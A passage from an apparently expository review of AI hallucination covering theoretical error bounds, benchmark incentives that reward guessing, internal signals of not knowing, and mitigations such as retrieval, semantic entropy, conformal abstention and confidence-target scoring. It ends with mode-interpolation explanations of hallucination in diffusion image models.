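| $\mathcal{A}$ | The statements that the classifier accepts | The 800 birthdays the model learned |
| $\delta$ | The gap $\lvert \hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A}) \rvert$ | $\lvert 0.8 - 0.8 \rvert = 0$ |

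The cut-off is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, here 1 in 364,000. Each sentence about the 200 missing people has a probability of 1 in 365,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Half of its test statements are true and drawn from $p$, and half are false and drawn uniformly from $\mathcal{E}$. It classifies all the false statements correctly and a fifth of the true ones incorrectly, so its overall error rate is 10%.

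The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $0.2 - 1/364 - 0$, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 200/1,000 × 364/365, or 19.9%, which is only about 0.2 percentage points above the bound.

The proof deals separately with statements above and below the cut-off. A false statement above it adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the classifier's error rate. The model generates that statement with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$. Below the cut-off, in the set $\mathcal{B}$, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. They add $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ to its error rate, which doubled is $p(\mathcal{B})$. The model assigns $\mathcal{B}$ a probability of at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$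 of this falls on true statements, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and none has a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest falls on false statements. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

The proof does not depend on the model writing one word at a time or using a particular kind of neural network, so the bound would also apply to a diffusion language model, provided that $\delta$ was small.

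### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the theorem needs a term, $\delta$, that allows for such a model. This term measures a weak form of calibration, which requires only that the model put the same total probability on the statements above the cut-off as the training distribution does.

We can extend the example with an "I don't know" sentence for each person, which counts as valid. A model that gives the 800 birthdays it learned and answers "I don't know" for the other 200 people then makes no errors, although its classifier still rejects 200 true birthdays. The set $\mathcal{A}$ now includes the 200 "I don't know" sentences, which the model produces a fifth of the time and the training text never contains. So $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels the 20% from the classifier's mistakes. For the model that always answers "I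 don't know", $\delta$ is 1. Both models avoid errors only by matching their training text poorly, because people who mention a birthday in that text state it.

Pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch. Suppose an engineer multiplied the probability of every statement in $\mathcal{A}$ by $s$ and rescaled the total to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$ at $s=1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

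Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training data would not be enough, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. A calibrated model would learn to say "I don't know" about as often as people do in response to the same question. But people write it when they don't know the answer, which has little to do with what the model failed to learn.

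The theorem therefore applies to pretrained models and does not prove that hallucination is inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues say this explicitly, although their result is often thought to prove the opposite.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only with an estimate of the classifier's error rate. The classifier does well on spelling because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing 800 of them doesn't help with the 801st, and no classifier could do better than chance on birthdays it hasn't seen.

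The training text can be used to estimate how many facts it is missing. The method comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The number of items that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, estimates the chance that the next item will be new. In the example, a text would need about 1,610 birthday mentions, picked at random, to cover 800 of the 1,000 people. About 322 people would be mentioned exactly once, and 322 divided by 1,610 is 20%, which is also the share of people the text missed.

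Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to put a floor under hallucination. Their example was a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Nobody could work out from other text whether it was true. If half of all such reports appeared only once in the training data, a calibrated model would make up about half of the reports it generated. Their model had no prompts and no abstentions. The 2025 version adds both, and supposes that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible ones. With at least 99% probability,

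$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \left(\delta + \frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\text{sr}$, the *singleton rate*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by $N$. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is $m$, which is 364 if every question asks for a birthday. If the singleton rate is 20%, the model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The last term in the brackets weakens the guarantee when $N$ is small. With $\delta = 0$, the lower bound is only about 8% for a million examples and reaches 18% at a hundred million.

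The errors come from facts the model never saw. The singletons, which are the facts it saw once, only indicate how many unseen facts there are. A model could memorise every singleton and get those facts right. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer it sees and guesses the rest, and its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. So nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate from these assumptions.

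The argument also leaves out some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala observe that books and articles tend to appear many times in the training data, since their authors and publishers advertise them. The argument therefore gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, though they are notorious for it. Court decisions probably also appear many times, so the singleton rate explains the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* poorly. The *Nature* version suggests that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The argument doesn't cover an invented missed payment in the bank's letter either. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors about a supplied document, since a system could check its draft against the document and discard what doesn't match.

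Such errors have other causes, and the more general bound allows for several. The network may be badly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A question may also be unlike anything in the training data, or too hard for any computer to answer, such as a request to break a strong code.

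### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training no longer aims to imitate text, so it could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has some chance of being right, as with a person's birthday.

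"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM rate each response from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a passable answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the problem by comparing the scores of two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The *Nature* version repeats the comparison and adds a second condition, in which the prompt states that only correct answers earn credit and asks for a best guess.

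| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature*, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, best guess requested | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would have put o4-mini two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini in 2025, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. By AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, o4-mini scores 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 33%.

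The last two rows of the table are more informative because they show the same model under different instructions. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its correct answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong ones by 56, so the answers it had been withholding were mostly wrong. Users would want it to withhold such answers, but doing so had lowered its accuracy.

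This shows that the usual tests reward guessing, but not how much hallucination they cause. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed effect is indirect, because developers choose their data, training methods and final models partly by benchmark scores, and so tend to keep whatever produces good guesses. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways cannot show how large the effect is. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure to maximize scores.

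### The case that hallucination is structural

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the second half of the argument. They hold that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current LLMs. A transformer learns which tokens tend to occur together, but has no access to the things the tokens refer to. It also has to produce some continuation for every input. When a question concerns something the training data barely cover, the network finds only weaker patterns, but it continues them anyway and produces a fluent but made-up answer. Better scoring might make a model say "I don't know" more often, but in their view the model would just be producing another learned phrase when a prompt resembles those that preceded the phrase in training.

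Their experimental evidence comes from a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each answer a model proposes against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. A database that contains the right answers will catch errors from any source, including a person who can admit ignorance, so the database's success is little evidence of what the model could learn to do without it. Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that their model kept giving false answers when prompts or fine-tuning gave it the option to abstain. That result is more relevant, but one failed attempt to train abstention does not prove that every attempt must fail.

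The need to produce a continuation is also a weak explanation for hallucination, because "I don't know" is a continuation. Hallucination depends on whether the model can produce that response when it doesn't know the answer.

Both sides expect pretrained models to hallucinate, and both accept that an external store of facts can prevent it. To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend something very similar but would not credit the language model with the result, so this part of the dispute is about what to call a language model. Whether the hallucination rate can reach exactly zero also matters little. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model which gives every text some probability must occasionally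 produce a false one, but if the probability of doing so is tiny, hallucinations will be rare.

The substantive disagreement is about whether anything inside the network distinguishes questions it can answer from those it cannot. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that ignorance "has no internal correlate" in a transformer. Kalai and colleagues' argument requires one, because without it a model penalized for wrong answers could only abstain more often whether or not it knew the answer, losing right answers along with wrong ones.

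Two kinds of experiment could settle this. In the first, which has already been done, researchers look for an internal signal that precedes the answer and works across unrelated subjects, then check whether altering it changes whether the model answers. In the second, they would train copies of one model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers, then test the copies on subjects left out of training. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, the copy with the heavier penalty should be no better at choosing when to abstain on those subjects.

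### Signs of not knowing inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each name. A sparse autoencoder breaks such a state down into a few components, out of many thousands, that often correspond to things a person can name.

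Across all four subjects, some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest examples were in the middle layers of the network, well before the model produces an answer.

To test whether these components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues altered them, using random components of the same strength as a control. Without any changes, Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the component for unknown names made it decline nearly all of them, and also made it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that component from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the component for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent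 facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the changes were big, about twice the size of the state they were added to.

The researchers found these components in the pretrained version of Gemma, yet changing them affected refusals in the version fine-tuned for chat. It seems that pretraining had already taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning connected this distinction to declining to answer. That is roughly what Kalai and colleagues' argument requires. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. Kalai's name appears on many computer science papers, so a model could easily recognise it without having seen his birthday.

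Anthropic reports that its model Claude declines to answer by default, a finding that surprised its researchers. On this account, a model hallucinates when something wrongly overrides that default.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to answer or abstain through the whole network. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The first contains questions with no definite answer. In the second, the model must answer from a passage that may not contain the answer. The third has questions that require several documents, one of which the researchers sometimes withheld.

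Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores each model gave to the possible first tokens of its response. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". A margin of zero or more favours answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. However, the margin was still zero or more for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

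The researchers then looked for the parts of the network behind the decision, among both the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the MLP sublayers, which process the information at each token. They gave each part a dial that could reduce its output to zero. They adjusted all the dials together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing the dials towards full output and then while pushing them towards zero. Parts whose dials did not move with the push counted as involved. Across the ten models, a median of 5.2% of all parts were involved.

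In these models, the parts that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. On questions where the model correctly abstained, the combined output of these parts favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, then shifted sharply towards abstaining. On unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway, the shift came later and was too small. Doubling or tripling the output of the abstaining parts reduced wrongful answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even without this change, the models abstained on almost a third of the questions they could have answered, so their errors came as much from failing to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions as from a general bias towards answering.

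The activity of the parts involved contained some of the information needed to decide better when to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to read that activity. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points more than the margin did, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also beat the margin on two benchmarks it had not been trained on, for all ten models and two larger ones. So a model can produce a confident falsehood even when its activity contains signs that the question has no answer, which Nguyen and colleagues call a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

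These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that ignorance has no internal correlate. They fit much better with the weaker structural claim that the correlate is unreliable, since even the classifier with direct access to the relevant parts misclassified about one question in five. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, some of which a model might recognise from their wording. It does not test questions whose answers are on record but were never learned by the model, such as a person's birthday.

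Neither study shows why the push towards abstaining is too weak. Training that rewards guesses is a plausible cause, but confirming it would take the second kind of experiment. The closest so far is a test in the *Nature* paper, where Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how SimpleQA would be scored. All four abstained more when told that abstaining would earn more credit, but not enough. When the scoring was equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three for a wrong one, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

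## How hallucination in text is reduced

A model that lacks a fact can look it up, which can add right answers, or decline to answer. Declining prevents wrong answers but nearly always prevents some right ones too.

### Retrieval and web search

With retrieval-augmented generation, a model does not need to have learned a fact in training. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, the software finds the case in a collection of documents, and the model only has to copy the year. This makes the input longer for every question, and somebody has to keep the collection current.

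In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval had cut hallucinations in its research tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested that tool and two others in the following months. They registered more than 200 legal questions in advance and graded every response by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. It counted as incomplete if it refused, missed the question or gave no citation for its claims.

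| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | Almost half |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, although the comparison may overstate the benefit. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to express uncertainty.

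The tools failed both at finding the right documents and at reading them. A search for similar wording can easily return a rule that applies in the wrong state or is no longer in force. Lexis+ AI, for instance, applied a constitutional test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had already overruled. The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. A better search engine would help with the first error but not the second. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain a mistake.

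These tests ended in May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products seem to have been older versions, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the rate for such systems as 17% to 33% in June. The study is good evidence that retrieval does not eliminate hallucination, but it doesn't show how often the current tools hallucinate.

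Web search replaces the fixed collection with the internet, where anyone can publish a false claim or plant an instruction for the model. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will still guess. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Training models to abstain

One way to teach a model to abstain is to ask it many questions with known answers, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. Another is reinforcement learning that rewards a right answer most, an abstention less and a wrong answer least. Both need extra training, but afterwards the model still answers in a single pass.

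*Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model matched or outperformed much larger models that lacked this training. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning were not consistently more reliable at abstaining. *EARS* (2026) reports a similar finding from the AbstentionBench tests, on which strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained.

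The training has to match what a particular model has already learned, which changes as training continues. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on new facts could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research finding that abstention learned in one domain transfers poorly to others and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A bank that fine-tuned a cautious model on old letters would need to retest how reliably it abstains.

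### Comparing several answers

A model that hasn't learned a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

Suppose a customer asks in which year the bank opened its Leeds branch.

1. The software asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
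2. It groups the answers by meaning. A second model compares them, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. "1987" and "The Leeds branch opened in 1987" go into one group.
3. It works out each group's share. Say that five answers mean 1987, three mean 1978 and two mean 1991. The shares $p_i$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. It computes the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

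5. If $H$ is above a chosen cut-off, the system abstains.

$H$ would be 0 if all ten answers meant 1987, and $\ln 10$, or 2.30, if all ten gave different years. The software groups answers by meaning because ten differently worded sentences that all give 1987 would also score 2.30 if it compared only their wording. If the software has access to the probabilities the model gave to each answer, it can use them to weight the groups instead of counting answers.

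The method requires generating ten answers and comparing them for every question. It can also raise false alarms when a question has several right answers, such as a request for one reason to open a savings account. Its most serious weakness is that it misses errors the model makes in the same way every time. If the training data contained a popular myth about the branch, all ten answers might repeat it and $H$ would be 0.

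Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found this weakness in a related method, a gate that combined three measures: agreement among three answers, stability when the question was reworded, and the share of the answer's words that came from the supplied text. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gave an unsupported answer to seven despite the gate. The models had picked one source and stuck to it, so their answers looked consistent and well sourced. When simply instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, both models declined all ten, but each also declined one of ten questions that it could have answered. These models are old and the samples tiny, so the way the gate failed is more informative than the percentages.

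### Checking claims against sources

FActScore's claim-by-claim check can also run on a draft before the user sees it. If the bank's draft letter says that the applicant owes £12,000 and missed a payment in March, but the file supports only the debt, the software deletes the claim about the missed payment or sends the draft back for a rewrite. A long letter may need dozens of these checks, which add cost and delay.

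A check of this kind depends on how well the checker understands the source. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case that discussed it, but the court in that case had struck the law down. A checker that looked only for matching text would have found the law in the opinion and passed the claim. Magesh and colleagues thought such mistakes were too subtle to let the tools grade their own responses. Even people found the grading hard. A fourth person, who graded a sample of 48 responses using only the written criteria, agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

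The source can be wrong too. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions to his opinion, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with working links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but until then a program that checked whether the case existed might have found it in their databases. In June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions on Lexis that carried a warning about hallucinated citations. The publishers now leave those citations unlinked, though both have at times linked a fake case to a real one with the same reference number.

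Some courts want lawyers to check for hallucinated citations. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

### Coverage and error

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. Any system can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. The share of all questions that it gets wrong is

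$$\text{wrong answers per question} = \text{coverage} \times \text{error rate among answers}$$

In the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai and colleagues tested a cheap relative of semantic entropy on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply these figures, which rounding could shift by a point or so:

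| Model | Check | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 99% | 28% |
| | Yes | 61% | 9% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 93% | 47% |
| | Yes | 42% | 14% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 96% | 49% |
| | Yes | 36% | 15% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 67% | 45% |
| | Yes | 34% | 20% | 54% | 37% |

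The "wrong" column alone makes the check look better than it is. Claude's wrong answers fell by 10 points, but dropping the same number of answers at random would have removed about 6 of those points. For GPT-5, it would have removed about 18 of the 30. The rest of each reduction came from dropping wrong answers more often than chance would.

Hallucination rates alone also made two legal tools look about equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on similar shares of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, left 62% of its responses incomplete. Its complete answers were more than twice as likely to be wrong as those from Lexis+ AI.

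Some methods set the cut-off to keep errors within a chosen limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques. Suppose the bank will accept wrong answers to at most 5% of customers' questions. It takes 999 past questions with known answers and records how well the model's sampled answers agree on each. It then lowers the required agreement as far as it can without the system giving more than 49 wrong answers. The limit is 49 because the method counts the next question as an error too, which makes 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

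If new questions come from the same mix as the old ones, the chance that the system answers the next one wrongly is at most 5%, averaged over the sets of past questions the bank might have drawn. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will answer very few questions. A system could also meet it by answering only 10% of questions and getting half of those wrong, since that is 5% of the total. It no longer holds if the mix of questions changes, for example when the bank launches a new kind of account.

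### Scoring with confidence targets

How much coverage to give up depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state this in the prompt, as a *confidence target* $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

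which is above zero only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. At 70% it expects $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ and should abstain. Ordinary accuracy is the case $t = 0$, in which a guess costs nothing, and AA-Omniscience's net score is the case $t = 0.5$.

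The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. The agreement check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 correct answers per 100 questions. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the same answers would score about −13 without the check and 34 with it.

Exams such as India's JEE already penalise wrong answers and tell candidates so. Announcing the penalty lets a model adjust to it, whereas with a hidden penalty the developer must choose one level of caution for every use. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt, the agreement check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. It helped even at a penalty of zero, where the system could not abstain and picked the better of its two answers. Developers would then have no reason to reject the check for fear of lowering a headline score.

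But users rarely state a confidence target, and a single target can't suit every question, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone. The proposal also changes only how people measure models. It will reduce hallucination if developers train and select models by the new scores.

### How often models abstain wrongly

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measured how many right answers models lose by abstaining. Each model listed the information needed to answer a question, rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average reached 0.9. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.5, and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. The share of questions answered fell from 100% to 87.6%, and the method took three model calls per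 question instead of one.

About 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model got right when it had to answer. Random abstention would have done worse, at about 87%. Still, the models gave up about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. In the terms above, that is a confidence target of about two-thirds. The tradeoff was much better on 300 open-ended questions, where five models had been wrong 41% of the time. Wrong answers fell by about 14 percentage points there, and right ones by about 3.

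Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them decline to answer. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Not all of these abstentions were mistakes, since a model may not know which option is correct.

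The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong answer, so that abstaining was the only right response. Abstention rose by just 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Sol must have chosen a wrong option on at least 88% of these questions. Even Astra, the most cautious of the eight models, must have chosen one on about a quarter of them.

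## Hallucination in diffusion models

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for four different faults in generated images. If a bank asks for a picture of a loan officer under a Swiss flag, holding a pen and a folder, the officer might have six fingers, the folder might be missing, or the flag might have a red cross on white instead of a white cross on red. The fourth fault is false detail added to a real image. For example, a model used to sharpen a poor hospital scan can add a lesion that the patient does not have.

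| Fault | Example | What the image conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible structure | Six fingers | The anatomy of hands |
| Mismatch with the prompt | No folder | The request |
| Factual falsehood | A red cross on white | The real Swiss flag |
| Invented detail in a restored image | A lesion | The patient's body |

### Whether one definition covers them

Aithal and colleagues define hallucination by probability. If $q(x)$ is the probability density of an image $x$ in the real data, the hallucinations are

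$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. In other words, a hallucination lies outside the *support* of the data, the region where real examples can occur.

This definition covers the six-fingered hand but not the other faults. A picture of an officer with a pen and no folder is ordinary, and so is a scan with a lesion. Replacing $q(x)$ with $q(x \mid c)$, the density of the image given the prompt or the scanner's measurements $c$, would cover the missing folder. It would not always cover the lesion, because a poor measurement may fit a healthy patient and an ill one equally well. Nor would it cover the flag if most training pictures with that caption had the flag wrong. The wider definition (content presented as sound that is false, unsupported or impossible) covers all four faults, but it combines several standards that each need a separate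 test.

A definition of hallucination also has to allow for novel images, since users may ask for scenes that have never been photographed. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally et al., 2026) therefore classes an output as hallucinated if it falls where the data have negligible density, memorised if it is very close to a training image, and generalised otherwise. The paper applies this to pictures of chessboards, which have at least $10^{44}$ valid positions. Software identifies the pieces in each picture and checks whether the position is legal. An illegal position counts as a hallucination, and a legal one that was not in the training data counts as a generalisation.

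No fixed set of rules defines what counts as a mistake in a generated photograph. The training data may contain neither an officer riding a penguin nor an officer with six fingers on a hand, but people call only the extra finger a mistake, because of what they know about hands and what they asked for. Even the extra finger is not always a mistake, since some people have six fingers and a user may want a picture of such a person.

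### Mode interpolation

The best-known explanation of impossible structures is *mode interpolation*. A mode is a peak in the data's distribution, formed by a cluster of similar examples. Aithal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a diffusion model sometimes produces samples between two modes, where no real example exists.

The simplest demonstration in "Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation" uses single numbers instead of images. The 50,000 training numbers came from three equally likely normal distributions with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The number 1.5 is ten standard deviations from both 1 and 2, so it should practically never occur. A diffusion model with 1,000 steps, trained on these numbers, generated 100 million samples. Some of them landed in the gaps between the three distributions.

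The cause is the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy sample should move. When hardly any noise is left, the true score is approximately

$$s(x) \approx \frac{\mu - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the nearest mean. At 1.45 this equals $(1-1.45)/0.0025 = -180$, a strong push down towards 1. At 1.55 it is $+180$, an equally strong push up towards 2. Almost all of the change happens between 1.49 and 1.51, so the function is nearly a vertical jump.

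A neural network has trouble learning such a jump and learns a gentler slope instead, so its push near 1.5 is too weak. A sample that is still in the middle during the last 20 or so steps can run out of steps before it reaches either cluster. The model's estimate of the finished number likewise passes through the values between 1 and 2 when it should switch directly from 1 to 2.

To check this, the researchers ran the sampling process with the true score in place of the network's. No samples landed in the gaps, which is strong evidence that the smoothing caused the stray samples. More training data and more sampling steps also made stray samples rarer. When the researchers moved the cluster at 3 farther away, to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the cluster at 2. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters in a grid, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

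### From numbers to shapes and hands

The next experiment used black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of 0.5, so no training image had the same shape twice. About 5% of the images the model generated contained a repeated shape. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation, because an image with two squares is not a blend of the pixels of two training images. They plotted that representation in two dimensions and found the two-square images between images with a square near the top and images with a square near the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the test with the true score, because reducing so many dimensions to two can change which points appear between others.

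They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Every hand was fully visible, but the model generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers. This is evidence against the common suggestion that models draw hands badly only because hands in photographs are usually small or partly hidden. It doesn't establish that mode interpolation is the cause, because the decisive test requires the true score, which is unknown for hands.

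If the explanation is right, a hallucinated sample should remain unsettled late in the process. The researchers turned this into a filter. At each step $t$ the model has an estimate $\hat{x}_0^{(t)}$ of the finished image, and the filter measures how much the estimate varies between steps $T_1$ and $T_2$:

$$\text{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \overline{\hat{x}_0}\right)^2$$

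where $\overline{\hat{x}_0}$ is the average of the estimates. Discarding samples with high values removed over 95% of hallucinations from the synthetic datasets and kept 96% of the valid samples. On hands it removed 80% and kept 81%. The labelled set had 88 good hands and 40 bad ones, so the filter would leave about 71 good and 8 bad, and the share of bad hands would fall from 31% to 10%. The price is about a fifth of the good pictures.

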